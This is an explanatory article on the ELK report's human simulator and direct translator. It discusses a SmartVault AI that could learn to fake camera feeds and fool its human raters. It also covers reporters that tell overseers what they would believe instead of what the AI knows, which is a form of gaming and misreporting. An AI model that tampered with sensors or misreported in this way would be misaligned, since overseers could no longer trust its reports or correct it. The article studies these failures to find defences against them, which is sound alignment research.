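# The human simulator and the direct translator in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report

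## What are the human simulator and the direct translator?

The human simulator and the direct translator are two hypothetical AI models that answer questions about what another AI system has worked out. They are used to discuss eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check. The direct translator answers by putting that system's own picture of the world into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person looking at the evidence would believe. Their answers agree as long as people can see what is going on, but differ when the evidence would mislead a person and the system's internal picture is right.

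Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the human simulator and the direct translator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. ARC described the core difficulty in its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under varying degrees of oversight, still uses the same two names to explain the problem.

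### The SmartVault

The ELK report uses the example of an imagined building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators. The owner doesn't know how to operate them well enough to stop a clever thief, so he or she leaves the actuators to an AI and can watch the room through a camera.

The AI has a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera would record if the system carried them out. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video would be rated highly. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions. The best plan against a skilled thief may be far too complicated for a person to follow, but anyone can see whether a diamond is on a pedestal.

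But the ratings depend only on what the video shows, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture rates just as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the scenario with a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond to the front of the lens. The human observer sees what looks like a safe diamond and approves, which nudges the AI in training towards helping thieves do this.

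Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they do not want to depend on it. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor at once, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is already in a bad position. A guard who walks in to check is just another sensor that the system could defeat, in the worst case by incapacitating the guard and writing the guard's report.

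Eliciting Latent Knowledge proposes using what the predictor already contains. Suppose a plan involves faking the camera feed, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will still show the diamond after the thief has taken it. It is hard to see how it could do so without representing the tampering somewhere, since the tampering determines the picture. This knowledge is "latent" because it is in the predictor's computation but not in its output. People understand what it means for a camera to show something other than the room in front of it, so an owner who got a truthful "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" could reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

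To get such answers, ARC would attach a reporter to the predictor. One can think of the predictor as having two stages, the first of which infers what is happening and the second of which turns the result into video. The reporter is a second output branch (a "head", in machine-learning jargon) that shares the first stage, takes a question in ordinary language and produces an answer. Building a reporter is easy enough, but it is hard to know what sort the training will produce.

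### Two ways to answer a question

To say anything definite about that, we need some account of how the predictor works inside. As a test case, Christiano and colleagues assume that it uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Each variable has probabilities for its values given the values of the variables that point to it. A very small Bayes net for the vault might contain a theft, a faked feed and the picture on the screen, with arrows from the theft and the fakery to the picture. Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of all the others.

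Suppose the owner thinks there is a one in ten chance of a theft, and that one theft in a hundred involves a fake good enough to keep a diamond on the screen. The owner then sees a diamond on the screen. The probability that the diamond is safe is 0.9, and the probability of a theft hidden by a fake is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the chance of a theft given the picture is 0.001/0.901, or about 0.1 percent. The owner reasonably concludes that the diamond is safe.

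The predictor's net is much larger. It may have variables for anything from the diamond's location to the voltage on a wire. The predictor takes the early footage and the planned actions as given, infers a joint distribution over everything else, and uses that distribution to predict the later footage. In the test case, the human labellers also reason with a Bayes net. They see the early footage, the actions and the later footage, infer the rest, and answer using the variables relevant to the question.

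For each variable in the human net, the direct translator has a function that computes its value from everything the predictor has inferred. In ARC's example, the human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for every position (x, y, z), recording what is there. The translator searches these positions for the diamond and sets the human variable to the value that matches its coordinates. It then answers the question from the human variables that a person would have used. If the coordinates put the diamond in a pack going down the road, the translator answers that the diamond has left the vault, whatever the screen shows.

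Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot specify these functions in general, or even say precisely why they should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's and the human's nets both predict well because they correspond to the same reality, so a correct translation would map the predictor's variables to the world and then the world to the human's variables. This is imprecise, but the right translation is not in doubt for the location of a diamond, and the argument doesn't depend on harder cases.

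The human simulator ignores almost all of this. It runs the human's inference procedure on the early footage, the actions and the predicted later footage. This gives each human variable the value a person would have given it after watching that video, and the simulator answers from those values. Eliciting Latent Knowledge says that the translator fills in "what the human should believe" and the simulator what the human "would believe". If the predictor assigns a hidden theft a probability close to 1, then with the invented numbers above, the translator would report that the diamond is almost certainly gone, while the simulator would report a 99.9 percent chance that it is safe.

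Three cases show where the difference lies. The question each time is whether the diamond is in the vault.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put, in plain view | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it, in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a faked feed | A diamond | No | Yes |

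The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only when the camera feed is faked. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for solutions, explains that when a safe diamond and a hacked camera produce identical observations, the simulator must give the same answer for both. The simulator can also use the action sequence, but in the cases that matter no human could tell from the actions what they would do. A human simulator therefore offers no protection, because the search would again favour tampering whenever it was good enough to fool a person.

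### Training on the easy questions

ARC's baseline is to train the reporter using only questions that humans can answer with confidence. For example, a weak AI could run the actuators, so that people can follow everything that happens from the video and the actions. The weak AI might sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that the labellers would notice. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these easy cases will still answer honestly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

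There is something to be said for the hope. The predictor has to build up an understanding of the situation anyway, and Christiano and colleagues grant that putting this understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions about it. The objection is that the training data do nothing to secure the result. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers fall from the labels. Write *a*ᵢ for the human label on example *i*, and T and H for the answers of the translator and the simulator. If the labels contain no errors, and the labellers really did understand every example, then

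Tᵢ = Hᵢ = *a*ᵢ for every *i*,

and the two reporters have the same loss under any measure of error one cares to use. Another million examples of the same kind would leave the tie exactly where it was. All of them come from the upper two rows of the table, and the reporters disagree only in the bottom one.

Assuming perfect labels favours the translator. People produced the labels by watching videos, and the simulator reproduces that process, so any mistakes they made would favour the simulator. ARC mostly sets labelling errors aside because the tie between the simulator and the translator is a problem even without them.

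Infinitely many strange rules fit any finite set of data, but this rarely stops machine learning from working. Eliciting Latent Knowledge gives the example of a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". Its authors aren't worried about this reporter because they expect the ordinary pressures of training towards simpler models to remove it. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it follows a single coherent rule on every input, and that rule is connected to where the labels came from.

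Training could therefore produce the simulator, though Christiano and colleagues do not argue that it will. They write that it is not obvious whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, would find the simulator or the direct translator, and they give no probability for either. They reject the baseline because training might produce the simulator, a verdict that depends on an unusually strict standard.

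### The builder, the breaker and the worst case

ARC runs its research as a game between a builder and a breaker, and one researcher can play both roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the humans might work internally, and the builder says what reporter the strategy should produce there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the same strategy might produce. The builder can ask for details to try to show that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would find the good reporter after all. If this works, the breaker must find a new counterexample; otherwise, the builder must find a new strategy. One round consists of the baseline strategy, the Bayes net test case, the direct translator as the desired reporter and the human simulator as the bad one.

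A single plausible failure is enough to reject a strategy. A failure counts as plausible if it is physically possible and free of contradiction, even if it is unlikely. Christiano applies the same rule in *My research methodology*, where he keeps looking for a better algorithm if he can tell a story of failure that contradicts nothing he knows about the world. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a discussion of the method, says more bluntly that any counterexample is allowed, however improbable.

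Christiano and colleagues set such a strict standard because they worry that a method that relies on people being able to catch the AI out may work well up to roughly human ability and fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to invent another. They want a method that works however far the models scale and whatever they learn. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, since testing an idea on paper against a simple imagined predictor takes less time than running an experiment.

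The breaker's licence has limits. A reporter that gives a wrong answer out of plain ignorance does not count as a counterexample, and neither does one that stumbles over an ambiguous question. The breaker has to argue that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better, which comes to three claims:

- The model understands the question. It would be enough, for instance, that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
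- The answer is clearly wrong. The question should concern something concrete that a human can easily grasp, and the situation should not be a borderline one. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake qualifies. Replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not.
- The model knows the answer is wrong. The best evidence is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

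The hidden theft meets all three conditions. A model that can predict what people say about diamonds and rooms understands the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", the diamond is plainly not in the room, and the predictor could get the video right only by taking account of the fake. The weak point is "knows", which Eliciting Latent Knowledge does not formally define. The report relies on case-by-case human judgment, on the grounds that existing strategies fail so plainly that a definition would change nothing. This seems fair for the vault.

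Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are not Bayes nets, and say the same of human minds. They expect any real predictor to be a messy mix of heuristics, correlations, deduction and algorithms nobody has thought of. They still consider Bayes nets because a predictor might reason this way about some things some of the time, and a worst-case strategy must work even then. They add that messy predictors will probably do something like Bayes net inference among other things, and that they found similar counterexamples in every other simple test case they tried, including an earlier version built on deduction in propositional logic. They also think it would be odd for a training method to produce honest reporters in the messy case but dishonest ones in the simpler case, where an honest reporter is easier to describe.

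The appeal to the rules is sound but persuades only people who accept the rules. Anyone asking what will happen in an actual network must rely on the remaining points, which are judgments based on experience with toy cases. Eliciting Latent Knowledge does allow that messiness could change the size at which a method fails. In what it calls a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets of up to 10⁹ parameters might keep working up to 10¹² in a realistic system, because most of a real network's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world.

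### Earlier versions of the idea

Yudkowsky (2016) described a version of this problem before ARC did. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* imagines training an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of a webcam, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The trainers want the AI to learn the concept "strawberry", but the labels record button presses, so the concept "whatever makes the button be pressed" fits them at least as well. It fits better when there are mistakes. If the second person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, the concept "strawberry" can't explain that label. Christiano and colleagues call this essentially the same counterexample as theirs. Yudkowsky focuses mainly on imperfect labels, while ARC asks which reporter training would favour even if the labels were perfect.

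Christiano had also written in 2021 about models that learn to predict what humans would say when they ought to answer honestly. A follow-up post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, comes closest to the two reporters and puts them in symbols. Let ω be an observation such as a video, *s* a possible course of events as the human conceives of it, P the human's probabilities over such courses, and O(*s*) what one would observe if *s* happened. Primes mark the AI's versions of the same things, and *c* is a map from the AI's courses of events to the human's. For a question *q*,

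HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(P′(*s*′ | O′(*s*′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer does the inference with the human's model, while IntendedAnswer does it with the AI's model and translates the result into human concepts through the map *c*. In the post's example, there is a cat in the room in one situation, and in another somebody has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. The map *c* matches each situation to the human concept of it, but inferring from the video with the human's model gives a cat in the room both times. Christiano worried that HumanAnswer might be simpler to learn, since it needs only the two models of the world and IntendedAnswer also needs *c*.

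## Can better training data tell the two apart?

The human simulator and the direct translator fit the training data equally well as long as every label is right and people understand every example. Different data could favour the translator, as the trainers want, but careless labelling favours the simulator.

### Labelling errors

Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get three wrong because a camera trick fooled them. The human simulator reproduces their reasoning, so it makes the same three mistakes and matches every label. The direct translator gives the true answer in those three cases, and training penalises it each time. Its error rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent, against zero for the simulator. More data of the same quality doesn't help, since a million labels would contain about 300 such mistakes. The simulator gains this advantage only when the mistakes are predictable. If a labeller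 presses the wrong key by accident, training penalises both reporters equally.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies. The trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. They could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and drop the labels that people then doubt. They could also look for the few examples that do most to push the reporter towards simulation, and recheck or discard them. It would also help if the reporter could learn from less data. If 10,000 examples are enough, training can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, though the labellers in the illustration don't meet that standard. But the reporter must not learn quickly by using the predictor's model of people, because that might favour the simulator.

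*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first tackles the case where the training data has no errors and the translator and the simulator fit it equally well. It suggests that a method which reliably favoured the translator on that data would probably still do so with a few errors mixed in. This order is sensible, but nobody can say how many errors such a method could tolerate until it exists.

### A human who does the tampering

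To favour the translator, the trainers need examples that would fool someone watching but still carry the right label. One way to get them is to have a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the observers, and then write the labels. The operator knows what happened because he or she planned it.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of if they looked. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds an attack that exploits number 9. An observer studying the video and the actions happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that the feed is genuine. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has detected the attack.

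This defeats the original human simulator but not a more diligent version of it. The operator's plan uses ideas that people already have, and the observer would have followed it if the operator had explained it. A reporter could therefore use the human's model of the world but draw better inferences from it than a person would. It would check for all 100 vulnerabilities, find number 9 and report tampering. It couldn't infer everything, since an operator could, for instance, hide something behind encryption, but it only needs to catch what the predictor catches. If the predictor foresaw that the attack would leave a normal picture on the screen, it must have identified the vulnerability, and the improved simulator should be able to identify it too. If the predictor missed the attack, the translator gets the label wrong as well. The training set therefore contains no example on which the translator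 does better than the improved simulator.

The difference would show up only later, if the vault's AI found an attack entirely outside the human model. In ARC's example, the attack exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocuous to people. No amount of careful inference from human beliefs would reveal this, so the improved simulator would answer that nothing is wrong.

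### Teaching people what the AI knows

If people lack some of the AI's concepts, AI assistants might teach them those concepts. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are proposals for training such assistants safely, roughly by breaking tasks into parts small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work, and that the assistants do science and honestly explain the results. An operator with this help could stage attacks that no unaided person would have thought of, and label them correctly. Even a reporter that did perfect inference in the old human model would then get some labels wrong.

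The counterexample relies on the possibility that people may need more computation to understand something than gradient descent needs to learn it. Gradient descent found the predictor's model because it fits the data, whereas people extend their models through arguments and experiments that they understand. For example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more computation than training the AI without one, so that nobody has an economic reason to skip it. The bad reporter would therefore use the best model of the world that people could reach within that limit. It would answer every training question correctly, as far as anyone could tell, but would miss any attack that depended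 on knowledge beyond that model.

This argument is a guess about relative efficiency, and it is weaker than the one about vulnerabilities. Christiano and colleagues allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. Under the worst-case standard, though, whoever proposes the strategy must show this.

### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent is so much more efficient than science, people could use it to improve their own understanding. Imitative generalization is a speculative proposal for doing this. It learns to predict how well a person would forecast after adopting each possible change to their model of the world, and searches for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. A person, with AI help, would then adopt the resulting model and use it to operate the vault and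 label the results.

Ideally, the search would add details to the human model, such as a better account of transistors, and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where the AI's model and the human's are built from different concepts. A variable might also keep its name but change its meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

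People who adopted such a model could still predict the video very well. But to label whether the diamond is in the room, they would need to know which arrangements of the new variables amount to a diamond in a room, which is the translation they hoped the labels would teach the reporter. Without it, they can label only the observations themselves, and those labels do not distinguish the translator from the simulator.

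People could also study the new model directly. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe giving us the simulation's code and a program that renders it as video. Working out the rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code, people might work out which of its parts correspond to everyday objects in a few years, and the match might seem obvious once they saw it. However, it is hard to say how they would recognise the right match for any model they might receive. If they only search for a reporter that fits their labelled examples, they may again get a human simulator.

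### Kinds of ontology mismatch

The standard example of a mismatch between human and AI concepts comes from physics. People think about rigid bodies and fluids, while an AI might think only about atoms. Or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI reasons about vibrating strings. The AI's concepts could also be higher-level than people's. For example, it might forecast social trends from principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any individual believes or wants.

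Christiano and colleagues find the physical examples useful but unlikely, and think translation would probably be relatively easy there, because scientists could trace how the new structures make up the old ones. They worry much more about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours, and may not be anything a person would call a concept. For example, rules of thumb about how to think might be tangled up with beliefs about particular things. They point out that researchers recognise some structures inside large language models but fail to recognise many others. They admit that these models may mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to find, and claim only that nobody knows enough to count on it.

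Eliciting Latent Knowledge uses the name "ontology identification" for the case where the AI does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the human's, and the difficulty is finding the correspondence. The report leaves open whether this case is 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining ELK problem. Much of the rest concerns models that themselves learn or optimize.

Christiano and colleagues credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with taking an interest in this problem long before they did. The earliest account they know of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc considers an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and may not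 appear at all, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

De Blanc proposes looking for a map from states of the new model to states of the old one, and another map back, so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the new ends to the old ones and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wanted to be at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would not be practical for large models. Christiano and colleagues think it would fail in the worst case for much the same reasons as the training penalties they consider.

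### Is there a correct translation?

All of this assumes that a correct translation exists, but ARC cannot define one in general. A logician might object that calling the reporter a translator does little to identify the correct translation. Training selects for a reading of the predictor's variables that makes the labellers' answers true, and there can be many such readings.

Some wrong readings of the predictor's variables fit the labels by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 yes-or-no labels and that the predictor has ten million variables that have nothing to do with diamonds and take each value half the time, independently of one another. Each has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching all the labels, so about ten of them could be mistaken for "the diamond is in the vault". With 40 labels, there would probably be none. But more labels don't rule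 out a reading deliberately constructed to fit them. A reporter could work out what the labeller would say and then assign meanings to the predictor's variables that make this answer true. It would be translating, in a sense, but it would give the same answers as the human simulator.

*ELK Thought Dump*, a set of notes relating ELK to ideas in philosophy, likewise places semantics, the ascription of meaning, at the heart of the problem. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, connect such questions to the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that two models can make exactly the same predictions with very different internal structures. They ask when one agent can guarantee that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts, whatever those are. Their agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent also has a hidden variable that accounts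 for the whole connection between the observations, so that they are independent once its value is known. Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable Λ can also be worked out from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, because any large chunk of the gas reveals it and distant chunks are otherwise unrelated. The requirement is strict because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, and Alice's variable must be recoverable in either case.

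Natural latents do not always exist, so the theorem's guarantee can fail in the vault example. While the camera works, footage from either of two different moments shows where the diamond is, which comes close to what the theorem requires. Once someone fakes the feed, the same footage is consistent with both a safe diamond and a stolen one, so it cannot determine the diamond's location. A correct translation may still exist, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that both agents make the same predictions about the observations in question, while the vault's AI is useful partly because it predicts better than people do.

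Christiano and colleagues reply to doubts about translation with cases where it is obvious what counts as translating, even without a general definition. One is set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that covers five cells and moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell. The direct translator looks for the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds up the probabilities of all histories in which that pattern appears at the given place and time. The human simulator infers what the people would infer from the predicted counts.

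If people believe that miasma causes flu but the AI knows about viruses, Christiano and colleagues would not count an odd answer about miasma as a failure. But an AI that thinks in terms of constantly changing physical fields should still be able to say whether a chair has stood there for the past minute or someone has replaced it with a copy.

The reply is enough to defend the counterexamples, but it is less helpful for training a translator. That would require distinguishing the correct reading from one contrived to fit, in exactly the situations where people cannot see the answer. Christiano and colleagues accept that a better account of what makes a translation correct might be one way to reach a solution, but they are unsure whether a solution needs it.

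### An impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem without ontology mismatch. They assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables and that every question clearly names one of those variables. Any failure they find therefore does not depend on the AI using concepts unfamiliar to its developers.

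They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward it is trained on. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements but is not in the report. The developers see only this report, so they cannot check an answer about sunshine against the facts. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

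An agent, in this framework, is a rule that gives a way of answering for every possible change to the environment, such as a move to a hotter country. It is robustly capable on a set of such conditions if its answers earn the highest expected reward under each of them. Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, human or otherwise, that rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. Write *Y* for the fact in question, *E* for the evaluator's verdict and *o* for what the agent observes. For an agent with an accurate model of the world, the two ways of answering are

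Honest agent: the *y* that maximises P(*Y* = *y* | *o*)

Evaluation simulator: the *y* that maximises P(*E* = *y* | *o*)

"Evaluation simulator" is a broader name for the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about it, one for evaluators that make mistakes during training and one for those that do not.

If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, meaning that the two formulas give different answers somewhere in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The reward depends on matching *E*, so an agent that answered *Y* in those cases would earn less than it could. This generalizes the earlier example of three wrong labels. The result assumes that training finds an agent with the highest possible reward, whereas ARC hopes for a method that produces the translator even if it fits the training data slightly worse. The proof also requires that the best way of answering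 changes with the conditions, and that the answer affects the reward only directly.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator that is always right during training but makes mistakes under some condition that doesn't occur in training. To vary the weather example, suppose that the wind gauge works throughout training and later jams at zero. Only the AI learns of the fault. The honest agent infers the wind from the other measurements, while the evaluation simulator answers that there is no wind. According to the theorem, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training may produce the evaluation simulator.

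The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. Since the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same answers are best for both goals there. An agent that is perfect at matching the evaluator under all conditions is therefore also perfect at giving the most probable true answer in training, so an indifferent strategy may select it. When the gauge jams, the best answers for the two goals differ, and this agent gives the evaluator's answer.

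The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either, so it may output the bad one. The theorem is still useful because it doesn't depend on how the evaluator got its answers right. Tampering operators, AI assistants and imitative generalization all produce a better evaluator, and the theorem applies to each of them as long as the evaluator can still be wrong about something outside the training conditions.

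The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty for strategies that depend only on how the agent behaves, but not for those that also examine its internal workings. It also does not predict which agent training will produce. When two agents behave identically in training, gradient descent may well be more likely to produce one than the other. The theorem would hold even if gradient descent produced the honest agent every time, as long as the developers could not know this in advance.

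## Can a training penalty favour the direct translator?

The impossibility theorem does not rule out strategies that depend on how a reporter reaches its answers, for instance on its size or running time. A penalty on such features, called a regularizer, might favour the direct translator even when both reporters answer every training question correctly.

Christiano and colleagues give all their proposals the same form:

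total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The positive number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the two reporters have the same answer loss, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss, however small λ is. Labelling errors make it harder for the penalty to favour the translator. With the three wrong labels in 10,000 from the earlier illustration, the translator has the lower total loss only if the simulator's penalty minus the translator's, multiplied by λ, is more than 0.0003.

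### Complexity

One candidate is a penalty on complexity. A human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, including how all the concepts relate to one another, whereas a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. Training the reporter on a single kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, could increase this difference in complexity, because the translator would then need only a few concepts while the simulator would still need the entire human model. Standard methods of keeping networks simple, such as penalising large weights, could serve as the penalty.

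The weakness is that the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translation is fairly short. It gets longer if the predictor represents the room as molecules, and longer still with atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues admit that physics does not keep getting deeper forever, but they think other mismatches between human and AI concepts could have the same effect.

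Their most precise example is the Game of Life, where people think in terms of objects and the predictor tracks every cell. The objects are small. One has four cells and stays still, and another has thirteen and moves in a straight line. The simulator needs the rules for how these objects behave, such as what happens when two collide, while the translator needs the exact pattern of cells in each one.

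Now suppose the objects are much larger, with *n* cells each. The description of a pattern grows in proportion to *n*, but Christiano and colleagues expect the description of the objects' behaviour to grow more slowly. For illustration, suppose the penalty is *n* for the translator and 1,000√*n* for the simulator. The simulator then has the lower penalty once *n* exceeds one million.

| Cells per object | Cost of translating | Cost of simulating |
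|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The penalty favours the translator up to a million cells and the simulator beyond that. Different numbers would move the crossing point, but one always exists if the translator's penalty grows in proportion to *n* and the simulator's grows more slowly. A large pattern made of repeated parts would have a shorter description than its cell count suggests, so the example works best for irregular objects, but under the worst-case standard one such case is enough to show that the penalty fails.

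So far the simulator has had to build its own model of people. A good predictor already has one, since people are part of the world it predicts, and a reporter that reused it could be an even simpler simulator. Christiano had this version in mind when he first wrote about the problem, but Christiano and colleagues leave it aside because preventing the reuse would not solve the problem, as a simulator that models people from scratch could still be simpler than the translator. They also doubt that the overlap between the predictor and the simulator could be used to favour the translator, and expect attempts to do so to amount to "treading water".

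### Computation time

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to do inference in the human model, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Looking things up takes longer in a larger predictor, since with 10¹³ variables almost any answer might require combining a great many of them. But the improved simulator does the best inference it can, which may take a lot of computation that the translator avoids. The amount avoided might grow as fast as the lookup time.

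A penalty on computation time can favour the direct translator only if the training questions require difficult inference. If they don't, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, and translation needs more once the predictor is large enough. Adding impossible questions wouldn't help, because both reporters might fail to answer them. For example, nobody can infer a message from its encrypted form. The trainers need questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that someone will find a suitable set, and they are much more hopeful about this penalty than about one on complexity. They would even be happy with a reporter that merely used a direct translator as one of its parts, because they think that would solve the hardest part of the problem.

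Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predicted video comes last, so a reporter that needs it is suspicious. Trainers could penalize the reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads. The penalty would also have to count the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips much later. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The simulator must wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip where people can see it.

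This order can be reversed. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then goes through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it finds a good argument that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this ever happens in training, the penalty rewards the shortcut. The search for plans could then settle on this kind of tampering, because it earns a "yes".

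Trainers could also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, since the simulator needs only a predicted video while the translator depends on the details of one predictor. But a simulator could check for the intended predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. This check adds little complexity if the intended predictor has a short description.

### Consistency across inputs

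The penalties so far apply to one input at a time. Trainers could instead compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. If two plans are nearly identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there is probably simulating a person. To avoid being caught, a simulator would have to give answers that are consistent across comparisons it can't foresee. Christiano and colleagues liken this to a result in complexity theory. A weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two provers separately than by questioning one, because the two have to give consistent answers without knowing each other's questions.

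They illustrate the idea with what they call strange correlations. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. Over some range of plans, the vault has a 1 percent chance of defending the diamond and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera to hide the theft. The diamond therefore appears safe about 2 percent of the time.

Some of the plans have an innocuous-looking property X, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory and help to take over the camera, so it assigns a 49 percent chance to tampering given X. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance at 1 percent.

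Given X, the predictor assigns a probability of about 50 percent to the diamond appearing safe. The translator reports the predictor's own probabilities, 49 percent for tampering and 1 percent for a successful defence. The simulator uses the predictor's forecast of the video but explains it as a person would. To a person, tampering and defence are equally likely explanations of a diamond on the screen, so the simulator reports 25 percent for each.

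| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond defended | 1% | 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

The translator treats the two events as independent, so it gives them a joint probability of about 0.5 percent (49 percent of 1 percent). In the simulator's answers, the events almost never happen together, because either one is enough to explain the picture. (Multiplying out the example's figures gives the simulator about 0.25 percent for both, which makes the contrast even sharper.) The simulator's negative correlation comes from human inference and not from anything in the vault, so trainers could penalise it. A real vault might only have the resources for one of the events, which would create some negative correlation in the translator's answers too, but the simulator's would still be stronger.

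A bad reporter could learn to remove the evidence. It would start with the simulator's answers and look for pairs of events that human inference is likely to correlate too strongly, given some property of the plan. It would then adjust its answers to counteract each correlation without changing what they imply about the video. The direction of the adjustment depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will appear safe. Running the predictor on many inputs to find this out would take more computation than translating.

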